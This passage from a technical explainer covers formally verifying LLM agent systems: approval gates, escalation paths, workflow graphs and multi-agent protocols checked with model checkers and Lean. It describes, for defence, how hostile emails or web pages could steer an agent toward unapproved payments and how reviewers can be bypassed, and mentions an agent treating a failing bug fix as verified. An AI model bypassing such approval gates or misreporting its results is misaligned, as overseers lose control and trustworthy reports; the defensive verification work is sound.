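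If the probabilities of the other components are known, a checker such as PRISM can at least compute the worst case over all the model's choices. Suppose the reviewer approves each unjustified request with probability 2%, independently of the others. A model that makes 20 such requests gets at least one approved with probability 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The true probability cannot be higher if the 2% holds whatever the model writes. That is doubtful, since a persuasive request is probably more likely to be approved.

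Secrecy can't be judged from a single run, because to know whether a reply reveals a secret, one has to compare it with what the agent would have replied if the secret had been different. Suppose a stranger asks the agent a harmless yes-or-no question, and the database shows whether a customer has bought a pregnancy test. The description allows both answers whatever the database contains, so the stranger learns nothing from the reply. But the real model might answer "yes" exactly when the customer has bought the test. Its reply would then reveal the purchase, even though each of its runs matches a run of the description.

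Secrecy therefore generally needs a separate proof. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents that attaches a label to every value, and proves an information-flow guarantee as a separate theorem. Alternatively, one can replace secrecy with a stricter rule about single runs, for instance that nothing derived from a confidential record ever reaches the email tool. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues prove a rule of this kind, with an exception for data that has passed through a trusted release step. Their proof assumes that the application labels its sources correctly and tracks every dependency. Tracking every dependency means treating everything a language model writes after reading a confidential record as confidential.

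### Is free choice too pessimistic?

*Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* calls the approach almost too conservative. The reported paths may not match anything a real model would do, and it can be hard to tell a design flaw from an artefact of the description.

How much this pessimism matters depends on the property. It makes no difference if code enforces the rule. The shop's guard passed the check without any assumption about the language model, so a better-behaved model could not have improved the result. If the check fails, the counterexample shows that the rule currently depends on the language model making the right choice. An attacker can search for an email that causes an unguarded payment, so it would be a mistake to dismiss that path as unrealistic, even though it may be very unlikely with ordinary customers.

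The objection is much stronger for rules about the content of text. If the model can write anything, the rule "every reply is polite" fails immediately, and the engineer learns nothing from the failure. Test runs are more useful for checking rules like this.

The debate is older than language models. In 2002, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, who worked on software for NASA missions, described checking a component against every possible environment as "overly pessimistic" in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*. Their tool reports that the component satisfies the property in every environment, reports that it violates the property in every environment, or generates the weakest assumption about the environment under which the property holds. In their example, two programs share a variable, and a lock should prevent them from using it at the same time. The component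 uses the lock correctly, so the tool returns the assumption that the environment does too.

If we treat the model as the environment of the unguarded dispatcher, the weakest assumption that guarantees the approval rule is that the model never issues a call to pay a large refund before an approval. Nobody can prove this about a neural network, but the dispatcher can enforce it by rejecting any call that would break it, which is what the engineer's guard does. Giannakopoulou and colleagues suggested using such assumptions as runtime monitors when the environment is unpredictable.

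### From telephone exchanges to autonomous systems

Four years earlier, Colby, Godefroid and Jagadeesan (1998), in *Automatically Closing Open Reactive Programs*, had used free choice to check telephone-switching software. A checker can only explore a self-contained program, but simulating an application's surroundings could have meant imitating millions of lines of code. They instead assumed the "most general environment", which can provide any input at any time. This environment could produce unrealistic errors, but one that was too restrictive could hide real errors.

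Trying every possible input value would have taken far too long, so Colby and colleagues removed all data that depended on the environment. Wherever the program made a decision based on such data, they let the checker try every branch. The refund description leaves out the language model's output in the same way. Where the orchestrator would read that output to see which tool it names, the checker tries every tool.

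Researchers who verified autonomous systems also used free choice, but to model the decision-maker's surroundings. In 2008, Bordini, Dennis and colleagues checked agents programmed in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions (*Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*). A cleaning robot might have a plan for the goal "clean" that tells it to go to a room and vacuum if it believes the room is dirty. The checker ran the agent's program and could inspect its beliefs and intentions at each step.

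Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, applied this approach to systems that combine logical decisions with continuous control, such as the movement of a vehicle. They separated the two, analysed the physical part with other methods, and model-checked the actual program that made the decisions, allowing it to receive any combination of beliefs and messages.

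For an LLM agent, the decision-maker becomes part of the unpredictable environment, so only the orchestrator and its rules can be checked. A checker therefore cannot answer some questions that Bordini and colleagues could. They wanted to verify why an agent acted as well as what it did, for example that the robot vacuums a room because it believes the room is dirty. For the refund agent, a checker can prove that an approval came before the payment, but not that the model paid because of the approval.

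## Checking tool-use workflows, approval gates and escalation paths

Many developers now build agents with frameworks in which they define the permitted steps as a graph. The code therefore contains much of the description that a model checker needs, so nobody has to rewrite it by hand. A tool can extract the graph from the code and look for routes that bypass an approval, steps with no way out, and failures that are never reported to a person.

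### Reading the graph from the code

A workflow graph has a node for each step of the application and an edge for each permitted move from one step to the next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts such graphs and checks them before the agent runs. Its graphs have one entry node and a set of exit nodes. Every node has a kind, such as "LLM", "tool", "router" or "human", and tool nodes list the tools they may call. Edges can be direct, conditional or parallel, or can close a loop.

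The graph leaves out all text. A router, where a condition or the language model picks the next step, has several outgoing edges, so its choice among them is as unrestricted as the model's in the refund example.

Agentproof supports four frameworks, which represent workflows in different ways:

- In LangGraph, the developer adds nodes and edges explicitly, so the tool can read them off.
- In CrewAI, the developer supplies a list of tasks and chooses whether they run in sequence or under a manager. The tool derives the edges from this setting and from tasks that need each other's output.
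- In AutoGen, several agents take turns in a group chat, and an edge means that one agent may speak after another.
- In Google ADK, the developer nests agents inside sequences, loops and parallel groups. The tool flattens this tree into a single graph.

Extraction saves a good deal of work. Xavier and colleagues estimate that a hand-written SPIN model takes about 60 lines for an email-sorting and answering agent with eight nodes and seven edges.

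### Six checks on a release agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to change its website. A language model writes each change, a tool tests it, and a router sorts it as minor or major. Minor changes go live immediately, while a person reviews the major ones.

| Node | Kind | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| start | entry | write |
| write | LLM | test |
| test | tool | sort |
| sort | router | deploy (if minor), review (if major) |
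| review | human | deploy (if approved), write (if rejected) |
| deploy | tool | end |
| end | exit | none |

Agentproof runs six structural checks, which depend only on the shape of the graph and the kinds of its nodes and edges:

1. The entry leads to every exit.
2. Every node that a run can reach has a path to some exit.
3. Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge.
4. Every edge that leaves a router is conditional.
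5. The graph contains at least one human step.
6. Every tool node names its tools.

The release agent passes all of these checks. The checks for exits search forwards from the entry and backwards from the exits, like the search through the office door's states. When a check fails, the tool can return a path to the fault. In one example by Xavier and colleagues, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority email but forgets to connect it to the sending step. The tool reports the path from the start to the draft, where the run gets stuck. A tester would notice the fault only after trying a normal-priority email.

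These checks show that a run can finish, but they don't guarantee that it will. The release agent's reviewer could reject every version forever, and the graph would still pass because it contains an approval edge.

### A gate on every path

The release agent passes the check for a human review step even though minor changes never reach the reviewer. If the router classifies a rewrite of the payment page as minor, the rewrite goes live without anyone reading it.

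Xavier and colleagues offer an optional check for this problem. The user lists the sensitive tools, and the checker deletes all human steps from the graph and searches again from the entry. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, there is a path to that tool that bypasses every human step. For the release agent, the search still reaches "deploy" through "write", "test" and "sort", so the check fails. If the company removes the edge for minor changes, the search ends at "sort" and the check passes.

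A path can pass through a human reviewer without containing an approval. Suppose a developer connects the "rejected" edge to "deploy" by mistake. Every path to deployment still passes through the human step, so the gate check succeeds even though the workflow deploys rejected changes. An engineer can find this error by deleting only the "approved" edge and checking whether "deploy" is still reachable. If it is, some path reaches deployment without an approval.

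A single review can also cover more than one deployment. Suppose that after a failed deployment the model repairs the change and deploys again. The reviewer is on every path to the second deployment, but has never seen the repaired version. The refund agent had a similar fault when it used one approval twice, and a similar rule fixes it:

G(edit ⇒ X(¬deploy W approve))

After every edit, the agent may not deploy until somebody approves again.

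Such gaps can also be deliberate, since anyone who can change the workflow's files can add a branch that bypasses the reviewer. Xavier and colleagues suggest making the check a mandatory build step that contributors to the workflow cannot change. They have not tested whether a skilled attacker could design a harmful graph that passes.

### Approval before deployment, or after it

Agentproof checks rules about order by combining the graph with a finite automaton, much as an LTL checker combines a system with a Büchi automaton. It checks only safety properties, so it does not need to search for cycles.

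An automaton for "no deployment before a review" needs three locations: "no review yet", "reviewed" and "violated". With the release agent's seven nodes, this gives at most 21 node-location pairs to search. The search goes through "write", "test" and "sort" with no review yet, then follows the edge for minor changes to "deploy". This moves the automaton to "violated", and the path to that point is the counterexample.

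A precedence rule requires one event to come before another. In LTL, ¬deploy W approve means that deployment cannot happen before approval. A response rule requires one event to follow another, so G(deploy ⇒ F approve) means that every deployment must eventually be followed by approval. The two are easy to confuse because "deployment requires approval" can mean either in English.

Xavier and colleagues include a sample policy called "deploy approval", based on the change-management controls in SOC 2, an auditing standard for service companies. They write it as "deploy -> F approve", a response rule that requires approval after the deployment, too late to prevent it.

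The published automaton for this form of rule gives a third reading. A deployment moves it from "idle" to "waiting", and an approval moves it back. It reports a violation only if a second deployment happens while it is waiting. The table compares the three readings on four short runs.

| Run | No deployment before approval | Approval follows every deployment | Published automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
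| approve, deploy | holds | fails | no violation |
| deploy, approve | fails | holds | no violation |
| deploy | fails | fails | no violation |
| approve, deploy, deploy | holds | fails | violation |

The company wants to allow the first run, but the response rule forbids it. The published automaton allows it, but also allows a deployment that nobody ever approves. The software may be stricter than the automaton. In the evaluation, it flagged a workflow that drafts an email with no review afterward, possibly because it counts a run that ends in "waiting" as a violation.

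Users cannot simply rewrite the policy, because Agentproof's policy language has no form for precedence. It has seven forms, including "never", "until" and "within k steps", but no operators that refer to the past and no way to negate an event inside "until". When Agentproof monitors a running agent, a developer can work around this by tagging every event except deployment as, for example, "harmless" and writing "harmless U approve". The automaton for "until" then reports a violation if a deployment comes before the first approval. Before the agent runs, the gate check tests for almost the same thing if the approver is a person.

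All 15 policies that Xavier and colleagues wrote fit into their language. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because they also designed the language and were unlikely to think of policies it could not express. The deployment policy suggests that a requirement can also seem to fit because somebody has written down a different requirement in its place.

A rule that requires the agent to anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it has a similar gap, because the agent could email the data to somebody first. The company probably wants the agent not to send the data anywhere until it has anonymised it, which is also a precedence rule. Response rules suit duties that arise from an action, such as recording every deployment in a log.

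### Parallel branches and Petri nets

The search through the graph follows one path at a time, so it can miss violations when steps run in parallel. Suppose two parallel branches each draft an email, and a person reviews both drafts after the branches join. Under the published automaton, the policy "draft -> F review" forbids a second draft before a review. Each path through the graph contains one draft followed by a review, so the checker finds no violation, even though the actual run contains two drafts before a review. Xavier and colleagues prove that their method misses no violations, but the proof treats every execution as a single path, so it does not cover this case.

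The gate check can also raise a false alarm. If the release agent ran its tests and the review in parallel and waited for both, no change could go live without a review, but the check would still find the path through the tests and report that the reviewer is missing.

Petri nets, an older way of describing workflows, can represent parallel steps directly. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which stand for steps. A transition can happen when each of its input places holds a token. It removes one token from each input place and puts one in each output place. A step that starts two branches therefore produces two tokens, and a step that joins them needs one from each branch.

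Researchers on business processes, notably Wil van der Aalst, used Petri nets to define when a workflow is sound. A case starts with one token in the start place, and the workflow is sound if it meets three conditions:

- Whatever has happened so far, the case can still reach the final place.
- When a token reaches the final place, there are no other tokens left.
- Every transition can happen in at least one run.

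Xavier and colleagues note that their checks for exits and dead ends closely resemble the requirements that every case can complete and that no transition is dead. None of their six checks corresponds to the requirement about leftover tokens. A leftover token means part of the workflow is still active after the case has ended, for example if an agent reports that it is done while a parallel branch is about to send an email.

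Agentproof can also make errors at nodes with several tools. For each visit to a tool node, it generates an event for every tool the node lists, although the language model may call only one. If a node offers both "search" and "review", the checker counts a visit as a review even if the model only searched. Many agents are little more than a loop between one LLM node and one node with all the tools. Their graphs contain almost no information about the order of calls, so the dispatcher has to enforce any rules about order.

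### What the 18 workflows show

Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each and tested Agentproof on them. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one had an exit that no run could reach, one had a router with unconditional edges, and one had a tool node without tools. Ten workflows had no human step.

Xavier and colleagues designed the collection to include known mistakes, so the percentages depend on how many they put in and don't estimate how often real agents have such defects. They acknowledge this and describe the results as a test of whether the tool can detect the defects.

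Whether a missing human step is a defect depends on what the agent does. Xavier and colleagues classified one of the ten findings as a false alarm and some others as arguable. They report a precision of 0.75 for this check, excluding the arguable cases, which implies that three of the ten were clear defects and six were arguable.

The evaluation also compared searching the graph with running the agent ten times at random on each workflow, 180 runs in total. The search found every policy violation that the runs exposed, plus one they missed because none of them took the path on which it occurs.

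The structural checks are fast enough for workflows with a dozen steps. On artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes, they took about 105 milliseconds, excluding the search for policy violations. The time grows faster than the graph, and going from 1,000 to 5,000 nodes made the checks 26 times slower.

The extracted graph could also be wrong. Xavier and colleagues compared extracted graphs with hand-made ones for 27 small test programs, and every node and edge was correct. But the programs were simplified stand-ins for real agents, so the accuracy on real code is unknown.

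The tool's biggest known weakness is that it recognises human steps in LangGraph by looking for "human" in the name. It therefore treats a step called "manager_approval" as an LLM call, and the gate check raises a false alarm. The reverse error is more dangerous. If a step called "notify_human" only sends a message and moves on, the tool may accept it as a gate, and the check passes although nobody has to approve anything. Xavier and colleagues plan to use LangGraph's own markers for steps where a run pauses. They consider explicit labels from developers the most reliable solution, but this works only if developers add them.

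The graph can also omit a dangerous action. If an ordinary function calls the deployment service directly, without declaring it as a tool, the extracted node looks harmless. The proof again depends on the assumption that the workflow can affect outside systems only through the declared interface.

False alarms also come from paths that no run can take. Suppose two consecutive routers both test whether a change affects the payment page. No run can take "yes" at one and "no" at the other, but the checker treats every conditional edge as open and may report a violation on such a path. An engineer can remove the alarm by adding the answer to the state so that both routers use the same value. If a language model answers the question at each router, however, the two answers can differ and the alarm is justified. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms arise this way.

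### Approving the exact call

A rule that "approve" must come before "deploy" does not check whether the agent deploys what the person approved. If a reviewer approves version 12 of the website and the agent deploys version 13, the run still satisfies the rule and passes through the gate. Agentproof could not detect the switch, because its events record a tool's name, the type of action, a decision and some tags, but not the call's arguments.

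The rule should therefore apply to each version x separately:

¬deploy(x) W approve(x)

There may be far too many versions of the arguments to list, but the checker does not need them all. If the dispatcher only tests whether the proposed arguments equal the approved ones, the description only needs to add whether they match, and it lets the language model choose a match or a mismatch. When the dispatcher lacks this test, the checker finds a run in which a person approves one call and the agent makes another. Adding the test removes this run.

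In the program itself, the orchestrator can handle an approval in four steps:

1. It stores the complete call that the model proposes and computes a checksum.
2. It shows the person the stored arguments instead of a summary written by the model.
3. It saves the answer together with the checksum and an expiry time.
4. If the answer is yes, it cancels the approval and carries out the stored call itself.

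The orchestrator should not have the model repeat the call after approval, because the model would generate the arguments again and might change them, by accident or because of text added to its context in the meantime.

A tool call with the same arguments can have different effects at different times. For example, if the call is "deploy the main branch", somebody may add code to that branch between the approval and the deployment, so the call should name a fixed version of the code. An approval to email a report should include a checksum of the attached file as well as its name.

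### Every failure reaches a person or a safe stop

An approval gate holds back the agent's proposed actions. The workflow must also have an escalation path for when a tool fails, the reviewer refuses, or nobody answers.

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes the possible states of a sub-task, one piece of a larger request. A new sub-task may have to wait for others. Once it is ready, the orchestrator dispatches it, and it is in progress until it completes or fails. After a failure, the orchestrator can schedule a retry, select a fallback such as another tool, or give up. Giving up puts the sub-task in a final state called "error", and cancellation is also final.

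They state 14 properties of this life cycle. The most important for escalation is that every sub-task eventually ends:

AG(created ⇒ AF(completed ∨ error ∨ canceled))

This formula is in CTL, where A means "in all possible futures". Other properties restrict single steps. For example, after a failure with no fallback available, the next state must be a retry, an error or a cancellation.

A sub-task can fail and retry forever while satisfying the other 13 properties, so guaranteeing that every sub-task ends requires a limit on retries and fallbacks. With three retries for each tool and two fallback tools, a sub-task makes at most 4 × 3 = 12 attempts. If each attempt has a time limit of five minutes, they take at most an hour, plus any waiting time between them.

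Allegrini and colleagues also state 16 properties of the agent that plans the sub-tasks and replies to the user, and some of these clash when a sub-task fails. In their example, a financial assistant gathers market data, calculates the risk and then invests $1,000. The properties require the assistant to reply eventually to every request, to start a sub-task only after those it depends on have completed, and to reply only after it has started every sub-task. If the market data sub-task ends in "error", the risk calculation can never start, so the assistant can never reply and the user does not learn that the investment failed.

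The assistant could avoid this conflict by replacing its plan with a new one, or the rule could allow it to report a failure early. Allegrini and colleagues state their properties without checking them on a system. A model checker given a small example with one failing sub-task would have found the conflict immediately, which is a good reason to check a specification before relying on it.

The requirement in the heading can be written as

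G(failure ⇒ F(accepted ∨ stopped)).

The meaning of a verification result depends on how the orchestrator computes the three labels. "Failure" can cover tool errors, expired time limits, refused approvals and exhausted retries. "Accepted" should mean that a person has confirmed taking over the case, since a message may go unread. "Stopped" should mean that no tool call is running, the agent cannot start another one, and the orchestrator has undone or recorded any half-finished change.

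The "error" state of a sub-task does not meet this definition of a stop, because other sub-tasks may continue. Halting everything at once is not always safe either. If an agent switches off the old payment server and fails before switching on the new one, customers cannot pay until somebody intervenes.

#### Time limits and people who do not answer

An escalation rule needs a deadline, because a rule that only requires escalation "eventually" would allow it to happen next year. Agentproof can express "within k steps" but not real time. If everyone is waiting for a reply, no steps happen, so the deadline never passes. The orchestrator therefore needs a clock that generates its own events, for instance one per minute. A 30-minute limit then takes an automaton with 32 locations, which a checker can easily handle.

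Allegrini and colleagues' life cycle has no state for waiting for a person. An engineer can add one and model the person as able to accept, refuse or never answer. Because an answer may never come, the guarantee has to rest on time limits, as with the refund agent. For example, the orchestrator could notify one employee, notify a second after 15 minutes without an answer, and begin a safe stop after another 15. The checker can then prove that within 30 minutes of every failure, either somebody has accepted the case or the stop has begun. The proof assumes that the clock works, but it holds even if the messages don't arrive. Proving a deadline for completing the stop also requires a time limit on the stopping procedure.

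Answers can also come too late. Suppose the second employee reads the message after 40 minutes and clicks "continue". If the description allows an answer at any time, the checker may find a run in which the agent stops safely and then deploys anyway. To prevent this, the orchestrator should cancel the request when the time runs out. An expired request must also count as a refusal.

Escalation covers only failures that the software can detect. If a language model wrongly reports success, no failure event occurs, so neither the clock nor the retry limit triggers escalation.

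### Checking what each step needs from earlier ones

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Lean4Agent*. An agent was fixing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. In the step that was supposed to verify the fix, the agent treated it as correct although some tests still failed.

Their framework uses Lean to check workflows in three layers. The first layer is structural, like the checks in Agentproof, but it also tracks data. For example, it reports an error if a step reads a variable that no earlier step has written.

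In the second layer, each step has preconditions that must hold before it starts and postconditions that should hold when it finishes. Lean checks that earlier steps establish every precondition. In one workflow, a step was supposed to test a repair using evidence from the previous step, but each step ran in a fresh context, so the evidence was never available. A person reading the instructions could easily miss this mismatch.

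The check assumes that a language model can produce a result satisfying a step's postconditions whenever the step's preconditions hold. This assumption, called LLMExec, is nearly the opposite of assuming that the model could choose anything. A workflow that passes is consistent if every step succeeds, but passing guarantees nothing about what happens when a step goes wrong. The check is therefore useful for finding badly designed workflows, but much less useful for proving that an agent cannot cause harm.

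The third layer examines a recorded run to find the step where a condition failed, as it did to locate the faulty verification step in the Django case. Lean or other software evaluates the conditions where it can, but another language model had to judge 158 of the 1,460 conditions in the tested workflows.

Wang and colleagues tested whether passing the second layer predicts success. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows and their conditions, then randomly selected three workflows that passed and three that failed for each of two benchmarks, and ran the selected workflows with five other models.

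| Benchmark | Passing workflows | Failing workflows | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | 58.27% | 43.47% | 14.80 points |
| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.60% | 27.53% | 9.07 points |

The differences are large, but each benchmark had only six workflows. Even if all three passing workflows had outscored all three failing ones, that result would occur by chance one time in 20. Using five models makes the scores for these six workflows more precise, but does not show how other workflows would perform.

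Wang and colleagues' repairs are better evidence that the check finds real faults. When they gave the steps of the faulty coding workflow access to the earlier conversation, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 52% to 62%, or five more problems out of 50, and GLM-5's rose from 48% to 60%.

A language model also wrote the conditions, so they could have been wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed all 1,460 by hand and found 36 errors, or about 2.5%. Almost all of these made a condition too permissive. Correcting them did not change any of the 12 verdicts, but in an approval gate, a single overly permissive condition could let an unapproved action through.

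## Checking interaction protocols and communication topology

In a workflow graph, one orchestrator controls which step comes next. Many systems instead run several agents at the same time, each with its own loop, that exchange messages. No single program determines the order of events, so the system can fail even if every agent's own workflow is sound.

Suppose the refund shop divides the work among three agents. A reader opens emails and web pages, a clerk decides what the customer should get, and a payer holds the payment tool. The interaction protocol includes rules about the order of messages, such as "The clerk may request a payment only after the reader has sent a summary." "The reader cannot send anything to the payer" describes the communication topology, which is the set of links between agents that can message each other.

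The shop has to check both the protocol and the topology. Even if all messages come in the right order, a hostile web page may trigger a payment if the reader can write to the payer's inbox. Without that access, the clerk and the payer could still each wait for the other, and then no customer gets a refund.

### Two agents that wait for each other

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a developer agent and a test agent share a code repository and a build server. Each resource has a lock that only one agent can hold at a time. The developer agent locks the repository first and then the server, while the test agent locks them in the opposite order.

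In a simple description, each agent can be in one of four positions: holding no lock, holding its first lock, holding both locks, or finished with both locks released. This gives 16 pairs of positions. Three are impossible because both agents would hold the same lock, and the other 13 are reachable. In one of these, the developer holds the repository and waits for the server while the test agent holds the server and waits for the repository, so neither can ever proceed.

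This is a deadlock, a reachable state in which no agent can take a step even though some have not finished. A checker finds it using the same search as in the office door example, and the counterexample has two steps, in which each agent takes its first lock.

Testers can easily miss this fault, because it appears only if both agents take their first locks at nearly the same time. Xia and colleagues had LLM agents run a protocol with this fault and one other, and none of the nine runs deadlocked. They repaired the protocol so that neither agent ever holds both locks. Another common remedy is to make all agents take locks in the same order.

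Messages can cause deadlocks too. If the clerk sends the order number only after the payer has confirmed the amount, and the payer confirms only after it has the order number, both wait forever.

### Dialogue protocols before language models

Walton, in *Model Checking Agent Dialogues*, used SPIN to look for such faults long before LLM agents existed. Agent communication standards at the time defined messages by the sender's state of mind. For instance, an agent that received an "inform" message was entitled to assume that the sender believed its content. But an outside observer has no general way to verify what a program believes.

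Walton therefore separated the dialogue from the reasoning. His protocol language, MAP, specifies which messages an agent may send at each point. When the agent has to make a decision, the protocol calls an external procedure, which can be of any complexity and today could be a language model.

In his example, a seller makes an offer, and the buyer accepts, rejects or proposes another price. The protocol as printed seems to contain a fault. If the buyer times out waiting for the first offer, it does nothing further, but the seller restarts its wait after every timeout. An offer that arrives after the buyer has timed out therefore leaves the seller waiting forever.

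*No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* (Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero, 2026) proposes checking what LLM agents say as well as when they say it. The method translates an agent's assertions into logic and tests whether they contradict each other or a list of required properties. This is a position paper without experiments, and the method depends on reliably translating free text into logic, which the paper lists as an open problem. Checking one transcript also doesn't show what the agent will say in the next conversation.

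### Can a web page reach the payment tool?

For questions about topology, one can leave out the order of messages and draw a graph of who can pass information to whom. It should include stores and tools as well as agents. Suppose the shop's system looks like this, with a filter that removes instructions from the reader's summaries:

| From | Can pass information to |
|---|---|
| Web page | reader |
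| Reader | filter, shared notes |
| Filter | clerk |
| Clerk | payer, shared notes |
| Shared notes | clerk, payer |

The shop wants to know whether text from an untrusted web page can reach the payer without passing through the filter. As with the gate check for human reviewers, the checker deletes the filter and searches from the page. The search reaches the payer through the reader, which has no direct link to the payer but can write shared notes that the payer reads.

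If the shop sends the reader's notes through the filter too, a search with the filter removed stops at the reader. Every remaining path therefore goes through the filter, but this doesn't show that the filter catches every attack.

As with confidential records, anything an agent sends counts in the graph as possibly influenced by everything it has read. The shop can weaken this influence by restricting what the reader can send to the clerk, for example to an order number and one of five complaint categories. The attacker's wording then never reaches the clerk, though the attacker may still be able to choose the category.

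The order of events makes some paths in the graph impossible. Suppose the payer reads the notes only at the start of each case, before the reader opens any page. Text from a page then cannot reach the payer during the same case, and a checker that also has the protocol can dismiss the alarm. But if the shop keeps the notes from one case to the next, text from Monday's page can reach the payer on Tuesday. The description must include how long the shop keeps the notes.

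### What each additional agent costs

Searching the topology takes little computation, because 50 agents and stores have at most 50 × 49 = 2,450 directed links between them. Checking a protocol takes much more, because k agents with m states each can have up to m^k combinations of states.

Three of the tasks that Xia and colleagues checked show this growth. The agents in these tasks share only locks and send no messages. The task with three agents had 525 states, the one with five had about 33,000, and the one with seven had about 2.1 million. These figures are close to 8^3, 8^5 and 8^7, as if each agent had eight states. The check with seven agents took 57 seconds. At the same growth rate, ten agents would have about a billion states, and checking them would take roughly eight hours if the time grew in proportion to the number of states.

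Queued messages multiply the number of states further. A channel that holds up to three messages, each of one of four kinds, can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 different contents, so ten such channels have about 2 × 10^19 possible combinations. A protocol usually rules out nearly all of these. The largest task in *TraceFix* had seven agents, six locks and 17 channels, but only 7.7 million reachable states.

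No known method avoids the growth in general. Deciding whether several concurrent finite components can reach a given joint state is PSPACE-complete. Algorithms can solve this problem using polynomial memory, but all known ones take exponential time in the worst case.

Some questions about groups of agents are undecidable. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses what a group can achieve whatever the other agents do, for example that the clerk and the payer can ensure that every approved refund goes out even if the reader misbehaves. If each agent sees only part of the state (imperfect information) but remembers everything it has seen (perfect recall), no algorithm can decide every ATL statement, even about finite systems. A strategy may depend on an unlimited history, and the proof, roughly, uses agents with different histories to simulate a Turing machine.

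This result does not affect the checks for deadlocks or untrusted text, which concern what can happen under all possible choices. ATL checking also involves determining whether a good strategy exists. Limiting the agents' memory, for example to a fixed context window without external storage, makes ATL checking decidable again.

### Repairing a protocol with its counterexamples

*TraceFix* uses a language model to write the protocol and a model checker to find its faults. The process has five steps:

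1. Claude Opus 4.6 reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the locks and other shared resources, and the channels with the messages each may carry.
2. It writes each agent's behaviour in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary code and translates into TLA+. Where an agent may decide between options, the code says "either/or", and the checker tries both.
3. The model checker TLC looks for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks or unread messages left over when all agents have finished.
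4. If TLC finds a violation, Claude receives the counterexample and revises the agents' behaviour, and TLC checks it again.
5. Once TLC finds no more violations, the software copies each agent's steps into its prompt.

In one task, four researcher agents write parts of a survey paper and work with a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. The analyst had answered one request from each researcher and stopped. The reviewer then asked one researcher for a revision, so that researcher sent the analyst another request, which nobody read. The researcher was left waiting for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer.

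Claude changed the analyst so that it keeps answering until every researcher has reported that it is finished. The reviewer needed a similar repair. TLC then searched all 7.7 million states and found no violation.

Xia and colleagues tested the process on 48 tasks they had designed. Claude's first protocol passed in 30 of them, including 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. The other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks. All nine tasks that involved only locks passed on the first attempt, so the difficulty came from messages, especially where an agent might have to retry.

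The 100% success rate holds only within limits. By default, each channel could hold three messages, and TLC reported any run that exceeded this as a violation. Five repair attempts followed timeouts, and each either lowered the channel limit or simplified the retries in the description. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that a simplified protocol may leave out behaviour that the task needs. They also rechecked five hard tasks with channel limits of three, five and seven messages. Four passed at every limit, but a manufacturing task took more than five minutes even at three, so its original pass presumably depended on a lower limit or a simpler description.

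The best evidence that verification helps comes from 270 runs on 15 tasks. In each run, the agents followed either a verified protocol or one that had failed the check. With verified protocols, the share of runs that ended in deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1% to 14.1%. (In a livelock, agents stay busy without making progress.) The average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%.

A rate of 14.1% is still high for protocols that a checker has found free of deadlocks. But TLC does not check for livelock, and the proof applies only to agents that follow the protocol. The agents receive their steps only as part of a prompt, so they can carry them out in the wrong order.

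A larger experiment compared four ways of running the agents on all 48 tasks, with and without injected faults. These are the results for the better of the two models, GPT-5 mini:

| Set-up | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met all objectives | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol in prompt, software rejects undeclared channels and locks | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in prompt only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
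| Software manages all messages and locks | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The first three set-ups all use the verified protocols, so the differences between them show the effect of enforcement rather than verification. The chat room has neither a protocol nor locks, so its poor result does not isolate the effect of verification either.

### Local programs that fit together by construction

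*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) avoids searching for deadlocks. A message sequence chart has a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. Telecommunications engineers have long used these charts to describe protocols.

In their language, a developer writes one program for the whole group, using messages, local actions, conditions and loops. An action can be a call to a language model, a tool or a person, and the theory makes no assumption about the answer. Every condition and loop has an owner, the one agent that decides which way the program goes.

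Software then derives a separate program for each agent. A message from the clerk to the payer becomes a "send" in the clerk's program and a "receive" in the payer's, and does not appear in the reader's. The software also adds control messages so that the owner of each decision tells the other agents involved what it decided.

These extra messages are necessary. Suppose agent A tosses a coin until it gets tails, and agent B has to do one piece of work for every head. B cannot see the coin, so A has to tell it when to stop.

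In a more realistic example, a planner always sends its plan to an executor and sometimes also to a reviewer. An orchestrator collects the executor's result and the review, if there is one. If the executor finishes first and the orchestrator processes whatever arrives first, it may finish without the review. The control message indicates whether a review is coming, and the orchestrator waits if one is.

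Bollig and colleagues prove that the derived programs are free of deadlocks, meaning that every partial run can continue to a complete one. They also prove that the complete runs are exactly those of the original program, apart from the control messages. The proofs, which have been checked in Lean, use induction on the program's structure rather than listing its states, so they hold for any number of agents.

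The correspondence between the programs covers only runs that end, so it assumes that every loop terminates, and the proofs do not cover a call to a language model that never returns. The language also has no locks, and the theorem does not cover what happens inside actions, so agents can still block each other if two actions each wait for a lock in an outside database.

A language model can also write the global program while the system is running. Bollig and colleagues asked six models to divide a small calculation among three agents, ten times each. Three models never produced a valid program, even with up to eight attempts per run. GPT-4.1 produced a valid program at the first attempt in all ten runs, but only six of its programs gave the right answer. The instructions said the whole result should be 0 if a division by zero occurred, but the faulty programs set only that division to 0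 and returned −10. The models are old and the test was small, but it shows that a program can coordinate agents correctly and still do the wrong task.

### Agents that act on outdated information

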